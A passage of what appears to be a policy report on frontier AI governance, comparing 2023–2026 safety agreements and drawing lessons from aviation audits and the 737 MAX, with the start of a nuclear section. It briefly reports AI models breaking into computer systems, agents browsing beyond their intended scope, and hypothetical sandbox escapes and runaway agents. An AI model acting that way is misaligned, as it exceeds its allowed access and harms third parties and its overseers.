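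Common rules can also favour large companies, because compliance takes a smaller share of their revenue. If audits and documentation cost $20 million a year, that is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $10 billion and 20% for one that earns $100 million. California and New York therefore limit their main duties to large developers. According to a third article in Lawfare, startups dispute that this protects them from higher compliance costs. For instance, a large customer might demand the same documents from all its suppliers, including small ones.

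Agreement among the leading companies does little to answer the objection. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all published similar proposals within five weeks. The companies may agree because they see the same danger, or because they would all benefit from rules that newcomers struggle to meet. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally acquire regulation and have it designed for their own benefit.

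In their race model, Armstrong and colleagues find that fewer teams usually mean less risk, and they suggest encouraging groups to merge. If so, rules that drive out small competitors could reduce accidents. But the model doesn't include how a concentrated industry affects prices, political power and a government's ability to refuse a company it depends on, so safety grounds alone are not enough to dismiss the objection to such rules.

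Some protocols entrench incumbents much less than others. An air gap for cyber evaluations restricts only developers whose models can attack other computers, and the burden is greatest for those that run the most tests. A public fund could pay for small developers' audits, with contributions proportional to revenue. A cap on the pace of progress carries the greatest danger of entrenchment, so the case for keeping the leading companies from setting the limit is strongest there.

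## What governments and companies have agreed, and how far they have kept to it

Since 2023, governments and companies have agreed on several sets of rules for advanced AI, but none of them limits how fast developers may improve their models. The rules mostly concern testing, openness and incident reporting, and only the EU's code is backed by a law with fines.

### Six agreements compared

The Group of Seven (G7), a group of large, rich democracies, adopted a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023 under its Hiroshima Process. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) collects companies' reports on how they follow the code, and 20 organisations reported in the first round in 2025. Companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and the EU published its code in July 2025.

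Three more agreements date from the autumn of 2026. The leaders of Finland and Norway launched the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September, according to Hindustan Times (2026). President Trump and six technology executives signed the one-page White House accord on 29 September, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Nine national leaders and nine companies signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* on 9 November, according to the text from the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

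| Agreement | Signatories | Notable absences | Main duties | Legal force | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code | G7 governments and the EU adopted it; companies choose whether to report | China; Meta and xAI did not report in the first round | Eleven actions, including testing, security and incident reporting | None | The OECD publishes companies' answers but does not verify them |
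| Seoul commitments | 20 companies, three of them Chinese | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Publish a safety framework; do not develop or deploy a model whose risks cannot be kept below its thresholds | None | Companies' own publications |
| EU code | More than 20 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI signed only the safety chapter | Meta, Chinese developers | Assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents, keep records | Voluntary, but a way to comply with a binding law | The EU's AI Office can demand documents and test models |
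| Call for Control | 22 political leaders | United States, China, Britain, France | Asks companies for testing before release and governments for common standards | None | None yet; proposes exploring a UN institution that could enable verification |
| White House accord | President Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft, Amazon | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | None | Each company's own auditor and board |
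| Paris Declaration | Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone; nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI | United States, China, Google, Meta | Disclose risks, support outside evaluation, build shutdown mechanisms, share incident information | None | None yet; plans a common evaluation framework and a public store of results |

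Counts of the Paris signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names ten companies, including the Japanese developer Sakana AI, but only six countries, which do not include Britain, Japan or Sierra Leone. The declaration was open to further signatures, which may explain part of the difference.

Anthropic and OpenAI have joined every agreement open to them, while other companies have joined only some. Microsoft signed in Paris but not at the White House, and Google did the reverse. Meta joined the Seoul commitments and the accord, neither of which has legal force, but refused to sign the EU code.

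The ten Dumfries House Principles are the newest and least demanding text. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity, published them on 4 December 2026 after two meetings hosted by King Charles III. AP's *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* reports that representatives of Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the launch. One principle calls for rigorous testing of capabilities that could cause serious or irreversible harm. According to ABC Color's *Carlos III reúne a líderes de la IA al publicarse diez principios* (2026), the document offers values and limits to guide decisions and does not aim to prescribe a regulatory system.

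### The law behind the EU code

Signing the EU code is optional, but the EU's AI Act applies to any company that offers general-purpose models in the EU, wherever it is based. Developers of models with "systemic risk", the law's term for the most capable models, must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Signatories can use the code to show that they meet these duties. Meta, which has not signed, has the same duties but must show compliance another way.

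The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Commission has been able to use its enforcement powers over these models since 2 August 2026. It can request documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

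No fine or recall under these powers appears to have become public by early December 2026. Four months is too short to tell whether companies are complying or the Commission has barely started, because it has to gather evidence and hear the company before imposing a fine.

### One clause in six versions

All six agreements mention independent evaluation, but their wording determines whether a company could skip it and still claim to have kept its promise. This would matter if, for example, a developer wanted to release a model next week, before a rival did, and outside evaluators asked for another month.

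The Seoul commitments would hardly delay the deployment of a model. They say companies "should also consider results" from internal and external evaluations "as appropriate", which does not commit companies to obtaining any results. Companies also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing risks, so a company could keep this promise by saying that no outsiders took part.

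The Hiroshima code lists "independent external testing measures" among the steps that developers should take. The code has no legal force and sets no minimum amount of testing, so one short test by a consultant would arguably satisfy it.

The Paris Declaration contains two versions of the clause. Its section for developers commits them to "support" evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A developer in a hurry could say that a month's delay is disproportionate. A company that has never admitted outside evaluators could cite its existing practice as a reason to keep them out.

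The declaration also commits its signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, along with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". This wording is much firmer, but it has little effect in a country whose authorities have not set such standards.

Officials left out the qualifications when they summarised the text. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relies on a statement from the French presidency, reports without caveats that developers commit to making it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate their systems. Someone who read only that account would think the companies had promised more than they did.

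The White House accord does not include the qualifier "as appropriate". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the signatories' promise to work "with an independent external auditor or evaluator". However, the auditor assesses only whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". It could approve all of them without testing what a new model can do, and the developer might then release the model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. Each company can therefore choose an auditor it expects to be lenient, which is the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

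The Call for Control makes the strongest demand. It asks for mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. But only politicians have endorsed it, so no developer has promised to comply.

Under the EU code, the developer would probably have to wait. Signatories must bring in "adequately qualified" independent evaluators unless the model is as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process, or they searched early and found nobody suitable. The AI Office can ask for evidence that an exception applies, whereas a company that signed in Seoul or Paris decides for itself what is appropriate.

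### The accord's two deadlines

The accord originally had no dates. CNA (2026), quoting a White House statement, reports that members of the Trump administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and set some dates.

By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. The controls should ensure, among other things, that models do not get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies have committed to having minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim to have" an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

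These deadlines are easy to meet. A company can hire an auditor on 31 December who has not yet examined anything, and the board committee may have little to review when it meets a month later. The public can most easily check the announcement about internal controls, because anyone can see whether a company has published it.

The White House statement, as CNA quotes it, specifies no penalty for missing a deadline. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, so a company that misses a date mainly risks criticism and the president's displeasure. Those risks could matter to a company that wants government contracts or permission to export. California, however, requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so a company that writes the accord's controls into its framework could face a state penalty for ignoring them.

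Under an earlier American arrangement, leading developers agreed in August 2026 to a voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the government has not published the rules and that smaller developers are unhappy about this. Only the participants have seen the rules, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company has broken them.

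### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China signed neither the Call for Control nor the Paris Declaration. However, after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to add a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both announce the channel and a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November or earlier. The main difference is that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where the Chinese text has "AI".

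The channel could help keep governments from mistaking an accident for an attack. AFP's *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026) describes an October case in which investigators reported a "fleet" of agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent seeking information from a map app. Tencent acknowledged that some agents had browsed the web in unintended ways but found no evidence of deliberate targeting. If similar agents had entered an American power company's network, officials in Washington would have needed to know within hours whether the Chinese government had sent them.

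A call through the channel would help only if the Chinese government could quickly find out what Tencent's agents were doing and the Americans believed its answer. The governments also have to agree on what to report. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" would include a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would be at each end of the line. In mid-November, AFP reported that the details were still to be settled at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

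Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China also said both sides had promised more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The White House had not published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared soon afterwards.

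The American account comes from remarks to the press. On 20 November Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this.

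None of these statements shows that the incident channel is working, or whether the two sides held the exchange on testing methods that Bessent had said he expected.

Trump is interested in guardrails with China but not in global rules. At the same APEC summit, he vowed to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). Earlier that month, he had told CBS News that he didn't mind guardrails but did not want them to leave the United States in second place. These positions are compatible because an agreement with China would restrain the rival he worries about most, whereas a global agreement would let countries with no frontier developers help set the rules for American developers.

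The rivalry continued during the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and China objected. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future. An incident channel is much easier to agree on because neither country has to slow its AI development or admit inspectors.

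### Scores for the 2023 White House commitments

The best-known study of compliance covers an earlier set of promises, the voluntary commitments that 16 companies made to the Biden White House in 2023 and 2024. There were up to eight commitments per company, and they included outside testing of models and protection of the models' parameters. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang and colleagues, 2025) graded each company on its public disclosures, using a detailed scoring guide based on the commitments.

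OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their parameters, with an average of 17%. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%:

(16 × 17%) ÷ 5 ≈ 54%

A company that scored zero on this commitment may have had good security but published nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves. A company could also score well by describing a procedure that its staff ignore. The study therefore measures how much outsiders can verify, which may be more or less than what companies do. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments require companies to disclose, in a form others can verify, how they are complying.

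### How the Seoul signatories have done

The Seoul signatories promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR compared the policies of twelve companies, all of them among the 20 signatories. The eight signatories missing from the comparison include Mistral AI and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI.

A published framework can also be weak. SaferAI, a French non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the same twelve companies' frameworks in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Scores on its 65 criteria, which were based on risk management in safety-critical industries, ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%, so companies could make much of the improvement SaferAI wants by adopting one another's practices. The largest gaps included numerical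 limits on acceptable risk and clear conditions for pausing development.

These grades depend on SaferAI's view of what a good framework contains, and some developers would reply that nobody can yet calculate a credible numerical limit. The grades also apply to documents from 2025, several of which have since changed. But the lack of clear conditions for pausing is a problem by the signatories' own standard, since they promised in Seoul to set out what they would do if a model's risks exceeded their thresholds.

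A breach of the Seoul commitments is hard to establish because they call for public transparency but set no deadline for publishing test results and name nobody to settle disputes. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing the model's safety documentation. That August, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments. The company said it had kept them.

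### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

Under its earlier policies, Anthropic promised to pause if a model reached a capability threshold before the required safeguards were ready. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy removed this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that stopped would be less able to do safety research. It also found that evaluations often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Some safeguards for the highest thresholds, such as protecting parameters from the most capable governments, seemed impossible for a company to achieve alone. Anthropic also cited political resistance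 to regulation, which made the government less likely to hold everyone to the same rules.

The first reason has some merit, because one company's pause may do little for safety if an equally dangerous model appears elsewhere a month later. But a company could use the same argument to skip almost any precaution that slows it down. The difficulty of measuring danger is a weaker reason, since uncertainty about a threshold can equally justify more caution.

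The change also fits poorly with the Seoul commitments, which Anthropic signed. Signatories promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for a company whose competitors are close behind. Anthropic could reply that each signatory sets its own thresholds, but that would let a company meet the commitments' strictest promise by rewriting its own policy.

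Anthropic still paused some of its testing and training in August 2026, after its models' break-ins. But the old pledge was meant for situations where stopping would be far more expensive, which is when a company is least likely to stop voluntarily.

### Whether voluntary terms are a good start

Stanciuc notes that the signatories of the Paris Declaration set no shared limits on risk, and reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French presidency's statement. The signatories plan a common evaluation framework but give no date for it, so they could delay for years without breaking a specific promise. The shutdown mechanisms apply only to operations "within their control", which excludes copies of an open-weight model that other people run.

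There are good reasons to start without penalties. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal argue in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) that states can often agree on non-binding terms more quickly, because they give up less independence and can adjust the terms as they learn. AI evaluation is changing so fast that a treaty written in 2024 might have required tests that the best models now pass with full marks. Some participants would also stay away from a binding text. Japan's prime minister, for example, stressed after the Paris meeting that countries could take different approaches to overseeing models.

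Voluntary terms can also become law. In May 2024, the companies at Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks. Within 18 months, the EU code made such frameworks a way to comply with the AI Act, and California required them from large developers. Lawmakers had existing documents to work from and could see that companies could write them. Mark Zuckerberg has called the White House accord a starting point for industry-wide standards, and its signatories accept that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

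But a voluntary agreement can delay legislation, because companies and reluctant governments can point to it as proof that the problem is being dealt with. Whether it leads to law depends partly on how easily outsiders can tell when a company has broken it. By this test the accord is more useful than the Paris Declaration, though its duties are narrower. On 1 January 2027, legislators can ask each of the six companies to name its auditor, which is a more specific question than they can yet ask any Paris signatory.

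Britain wants to go further while it holds the presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China. AP reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to negotiate a global AI agreement for leaders to ratify in Manchester in November 2027. The plan would give the Paris signatories a date to work towards, but the agreement would require Trump to accept the kind of global rules he promised in Shenzhen to oppose.

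## Evidence from aviation

The AI agreements are too recent to show whether shared rules prevent accidents, so the evidence has to come from older technologies. Airlines have followed common international rules for about 80 years, and flying has become far safer in that time. But the number of recorded accidents can also fall because engineers build better aircraft, airlines become rich enough to replace old ones, or officials change what they count as an accident.

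### Separating a protocol's effect from other causes

The best test would randomly choose which countries adopt a protocol first, much as the Gujarat experiment did with polluting plants. Nobody has done this with international aviation rules. The next best test compares countries that adopt a protocol with similar countries that have not yet adopted it.

Suppose that Country A adopts a protocol and its accident rate falls from 4 to 2 per million flights. Over the same years, the rate in Country B, which adopts the protocol later, falls from 4 to 3. The protocol's estimated effect is the difference between the two falls:

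(4 − 2) − (4 − 3) = 1

Looking only at Country A would have doubled the estimate. The method assumes that both countries would have followed the same trend without the protocol. If Country A adopted the protocol after an unlucky run of crashes, its rate would probably have fallen anyway.

The effects of rules and technology are also hard to separate, because international standards require large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Comparing only aircraft with the same equipment would miss this benefit of the rules. Changes in reporting are easier to account for, because an airline can hide a scraped wing but not a crash that kills 100 people. Fatal accidents and deaths are therefore more reliable measures than all accidents, though they are much rarer.

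### Standards, audits and investigations

Fifty-two states signed the Chicago Convention in December 1944. It created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which now has 193 member states and adopts standards for pilot licences, aircraft, airports, air traffic control and much else. States can opt out of a standard, but they have to notify ICAO of the difference. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme* finds that only a little over 60% of audited states have an effective system for identifying and notifying differences. States without one may depart from a standard without notifying ICAO.

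National authorities license pilots, certify aircraft and inspect airlines. ICAO cannot fine an airline or ground an aircraft. States generally accept each other's certificates if the issuing state meets ICAO's minimum standards, but some also do their own checks. According to Flight Safety Foundation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sends inspectors to judge how well other countries oversee airlines that fly to the United States. If a country fails, its airlines cannot add new services to the United States, which resembles proposals to tie market access for AI to certification.

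Since 1999, ICAO has audited the states themselves. From 2022 to 2024, its auditors worked from a list of 790 questions, such as whether a state has enough qualified inspectors. A state's score is the share of applicable questions it answers satisfactorily, so 450 out of 600 would give it 75%. Every question has the same weight in the overall score, though ICAO calculates a separate score for the questions that matter most to operational safety.

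The audits revealed large gaps between the standards and what states did. According to AeroSafety World (2007), 68% of audited states had no formal programme for monitoring whether airlines followed the rules. States could also limit what the public learned. *Going Public Again* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that most countries chose to release their results as a one-page chart. Among 159 states, the average score rose from 62% in 2014 to 69% in 2024. Accident investigation was the weakest area, at 56%.

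Under ICAO's rules, investigators look for the causes of an accident to prevent another, and courts and regulators deal with blame separately. This separation gives witnesses less reason to conceal mistakes. The state where the accident happened normally leads the investigation, with help from the states of the airline and the manufacturer. The process often remains unfinished. The *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) from the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, counts published final reports for only 127 of the 203 accidents between 2019 and 2023.

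### From a near miss to a changed procedure

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots but not other airlines.

The United States set up its Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976. The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it because NASA has no power to punish pilots. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics send in confidential reports. NASA analysts can call reporters for details before they remove the identifying information and return it. If the reporter broke a rule unintentionally and filed within ten days, the FAA will usually waive the penalty. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

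Suppose three crews report misreading the same airport chart. NASA analysts search the database for similar cases and send an alert to the FAA and the chart's publisher. If both agree that the chart is confusing, the publisher corrects it and airlines brief their pilots. NASA cannot order the correction, so the system depends on other organisations acting on its alerts.

The formal investigation of a near miss in San Francisco in July 2017 led to a change of this kind. An Air Canada crew mistook a taxiway for a runway at night and descended to about 60 feet above the ground, with four airliners waiting below, before climbing away. The taxiway looked like the intended runway because the parallel runway was closed and dark. The FAA then stopped allowing pilots to approach that airport by sight alone at night when a parallel runway was closed. The airline's managers were slow to learn how serious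 the event was, and before they did, the aircraft flew again and its recorder overwrote the cockpit conversation.

These cases show how reporting can remove a hazard, but not how many accidents it has prevented. The number of reports doesn't show this either, because it can rise when flying becomes more dangerous or when pilots come to trust the system.

### How much safer flying has become

Airlines had one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights in 2012–2016 and one per 5.6 million in 2021–2025, according to IATA's director general, Willie Walsh, quoted in Transportation Today's *Airline accidents drop compared to 2024* (2026). That is a fall of about 38% in the fatal accident rate.

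Single years are much less informative. According to ICAO's July 2026 safety report, fatal accidents fell from ten in 2024 to four in 2025, and their rate fell 60% to 0.11 per million departures. But if the true risk had been the same in both years, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time. Deaths rose from 296 to 387 because one accident killed 260 people.

The counts also depend on definitions. For 2025, IATA lists 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, while ICAO lists 85, four of them fatal. ICAO's figures cover scheduled commercial flights. IATA includes cargo and charter flights but leaves out non-fatal accidents that do not cause major damage.

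Arnold Barnett, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), measures the chance that a passenger who boards a flight will be killed. MIT News' *Study* gives his estimates, which include deliberate attacks as well as accidents:

| Period | Deaths per passenger boarding | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | – |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
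| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times, in a shorter period |

These figures help us judge ICAO's case for its own audits. ICAO takes the lowest fatal-accident rate from 1975–1999, applies it to later traffic, and compares the result with the much smaller number of accidents that occurred. It acknowledges that better technology and other measures contributed to the difference. But the comparison assumes that without the audits and these other changes, the rate would have stopped falling in 1999, after decades of improvement.

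Barnett's estimates allow a rough comparison with the earlier trend. Between 1968–1977 and 1988–1997, flying became about 1.93 times as safe per decade. Had that pace continued, the risk in 2008–2017 would have been about

1 in (1.3 million × 1.93 × 1.93) ≈ 1 in 4.8 million

The actual risk was about 39% lower than that. It was 84% lower than if risk had stayed at its 1988–1997 level, but most of that larger reduction comes from assuming that progress would have stopped. The audits may have caused the 39% reduction, but better warning systems also spread in those years.

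The risk of dying in an airline accident differs greatly between countries. Accidents killed only seven of four billion passengers in 2017, but Barnett (2018), in *Airline Safety*, warned against concluding that the differences had disappeared. His later study sorts countries into three groups. In 2018–2022, the risk was about 1 in 80 million in the safest group, which includes the United States, the EU, China and Japan, and about the same in a middle group that includes India, Brazil and South Korea. In the rest of the world it was about 1 in 2.2 million, or 36.5 times as high as in the safest group.

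Barnett formed the groups from countries' safety records, so the grouping itself explains some of the gap. The figure for the middle group also predates the Jeju Air crash in South Korea in 2024, which killed 179 people, and the Air India crash in 2025, which killed 241 on board. Even so, joining ICAO clearly does not make countries equally safe, since nearly all the countries in the three groups are members and have the same standards to follow.

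### Do states with better audit scores have fewer deaths?

*International standardization compliance in aviation* (Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues, 2015) compared compliance with international standards against fatality rates among ICAO's member states, which then numbered 191, using a statistical model suited to rare events. Compliance was associated with fatality rates, as were national income and population. In the 2013 thesis on which the paper builds, Spence found that states with higher compliance had lower fatality rates, regardless of their wealth or the size of their airline industry.

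This is better evidence than the worldwide trend, because all the states had access to much the same technology. But a state that can afford good inspectors can usually also afford radar, long runways and newer aircraft, and national income only partly reflects those differences. *Flying safe*, a study by Khadivar, Fardnia and Walker of airlines from 70 countries between 1990 and 2016, has the same problem. It found that airlines had better safety records in countries with stricter rules and stronger enforcement, but also in countries with better air transport infrastructure.

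In 2024, ICAO's two regions in sub-Saharan Africa scored below 50% on monitoring airlines, compared with 77% for its European region. African airlines had 9.4 accidents per million flights in 2021–2025, and European airlines had 1.1. Africa's rate was 14.4 for turboprops (propeller aircraft with turbine engines) and 5.4 for jets, so the kind of aircraft explains part of the difference. The accident rate for jets alone was still almost five times as high in Africa as in Europe, which could be due to weak oversight, poorer airports, older aircraft or all three.

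A stronger test would be whether accidents fell more in states whose scores rose. ICAO has data to begin such a test. In 89 comparisons of successive audits, 50 scores rose, by an average of 21 points, and 39 fell, by an average of 15. But ICAO's analysis of the audits' impact does not compare these changes with changes in accidents. Small countries also have too few accidents for the test to show much. If a country's airlines make 50,000 flights a year and have one fatal accident per million flights, they will have about one every 20 years, so even halving the risk would be undetectable for decades.

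### Are audited airlines safer?

IATA runs its own safety audit for airlines, with more than 900 standards, and keeps a public registry of the airlines that pass. In 2025, registered airlines had 0.98 accidents per million flights, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. The rates for 2021–2025 were 0.92 and 2.40. IATA (2023) reports a similar gap since 2005, with rates of 1.40 and 3.49, and calls on regulators to include the audit in their oversight.

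Registered airlines make about 80% of the flights in IATA's data, so the sample is large, but airlines choose whether to register. IATA requires registration for membership, and airlines commonly require it of partners whose flights they sell as their own. A well-managed airline with an international business is therefore more likely to pass and has more reason to apply. IATA also notes that unregistered airlines fly mainly turboprops, which have more accidents.

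A rough calculation shows that aircraft type alone could produce almost exactly the observed gap in accident rates. Turboprops made about 3.7 million flights in 2025 and had 15 accidents, while unregistered airlines made about 8.2 million flights on all types of aircraft. If unregistered airlines had flown every turboprop flight, and registration made no difference to the accident rate of jets, unregistered airlines would have had about 2.4 accidents per million flights and registered airlines 1.03.

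That is the extreme case, because registered airlines also fly some turboprops. The table shows accidents per million flights in 2021–2025. All IATA members are on the registry. The "all airlines" figures include them, so the table understates the difference between members and other airlines.

| Aircraft | All airlines | IATA members |
|---|---|---|
| Jets | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Turboprops | 3.70 | 1.16 |

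The gap between member airlines and others persists when the same kind of aircraft is compared, so the use of turboprops does not explain all of it. The gap is small for jets and large for turboprops. However, many of the turboprop accidents involved old freighters or small airlines in countries with poor airports, and member airlines rarely fly in such conditions.

The published comparison of registered and unregistered airlines cannot show whether the audit makes airlines safer or mainly identifies those that were already safe. Identifying safe airlines is still useful to passengers and partner airlines, but it prevents accidents only if customers act on it. Comparing each airline's record before and after its first audit, with airlines audited later as the control group, would come closer to isolating the audit's effect. IATA had a good opportunity to do this when it made registration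 compulsory for existing members, because airlines that had not chosen the audit then had to pass it.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

Boeing added software to the 737 MAX that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and if the sensor was wrong, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. A 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

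The FAA had certified the aircraft but had delegated much of the work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. During development, Boeing gave the software much more power over the aircraft, and FAA specialists did not fully understand the final version. The FAA also agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. Other countries largely relied on the FAA's judgement, as the system of mutual recognition encourages, so its weak review allowed the aircraft to enter service around the world.

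Suppose a regulator has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in an aircraft. If a second regulator examines the aircraft independently and is just as likely to miss the flaw, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If the second regulator instead accepts the first one's certificate, the chance remains 20%, no matter how many countries agree to accept it.

The warnings also failed. The day before the Lion Air crash, the same aircraft had the same fault, and the crew landed safely after switching off the motor that was moving the tail. Their report left out important details, including that they had switched off the motor, and the airline put the aircraft back into service. After the crash, the FAA sent instructions to pilots but let the rest of the fleet keep flying. In December 2018, the FAA estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

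China grounded the 737 MAX the day after its second crash, the EU a day later, and the United States a day after that. The European regulator then carried out its own review before letting the aircraft fly again, instead of relying on the FAA's. The shared system did not stop countries from making independent judgements, but they did so only after the two crashes had killed 346 people.

AI security institutes that accept each other's test results would take the same risk. Having a second institute repeat the most important tests from scratch would cost more but protect against a shared mistake.

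### How far AI resembles aviation

Aircraft designs change slowly. The Boeing 737 first flew in 1967, and airlines still fly its descendants, so a lesson from one crash can protect passengers for decades. AI developers replace their leading models within months, so a rule about one model's weakness may soon be useless. Rules about how to isolate a test or report a model's escape from it should last longer.

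Airlines also operate about 38 million broadly similar flights a year. AI systems handle far more requests, so developers can measure common failures, such as answering a dangerous question the system should have refused, more precisely than airlines can measure crashes. But requests differ much more than flights do, and no AI accident has yet caused deaths on the scale that safety frameworks are meant to prevent. Waiting for AI disasters to become common enough to count would defeat the purpose of the protocols, so researchers will have to judge the protocols mainly by near misses and tests.

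Everyone agrees that a crash is a failure, even if ICAO and IATA use different thresholds for minor damage. Whether an AI's answer about a virus counts as a failure can depend on who asked. Laws on reporting AI incidents also differ on whether an intrusion that injures nobody counts as an incident. An agent's escape from a sandbox is much easier to define, so containment is the part of AI safety where aviation's methods should transfer best.

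Passengers can refuse to fly with an airline they consider unsafe, but this puts only limited pressure on airlines. In a 1988 study of American airlines, the economists Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman found that a serious accident cost shareholders about 1% of the company's value on average, and they saw little sign that passengers stayed away. Khadivar and colleagues also cite research suggesting that airlines close to a profit target are more willing to cut spending on safety. The victims of an AI accident may have even less influence than passengers, because many will never have been the developer's customers. For example, a hospital could lose its computers to a runaway agent made by a company it never bought from. AI protocols will therefore depend more than aviation's rules do on governments to punish unsafe firms.

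## Evidence from nuclear power

Nuclear operators inspect one another's plants, and many of the inspectors come from a plant's competitors. Reactors have become much more dependable since this system began. But it is harder to tell whether the system has made severe nuclear accidents less likely, because they are far rarer than plane crashes.

### Three layers built after accidents

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped from the reactor. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. The same kind of valve had stuck open 18 months earlier at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake but noticed in time. No clear warning about that incident had reached Three Mile Island.

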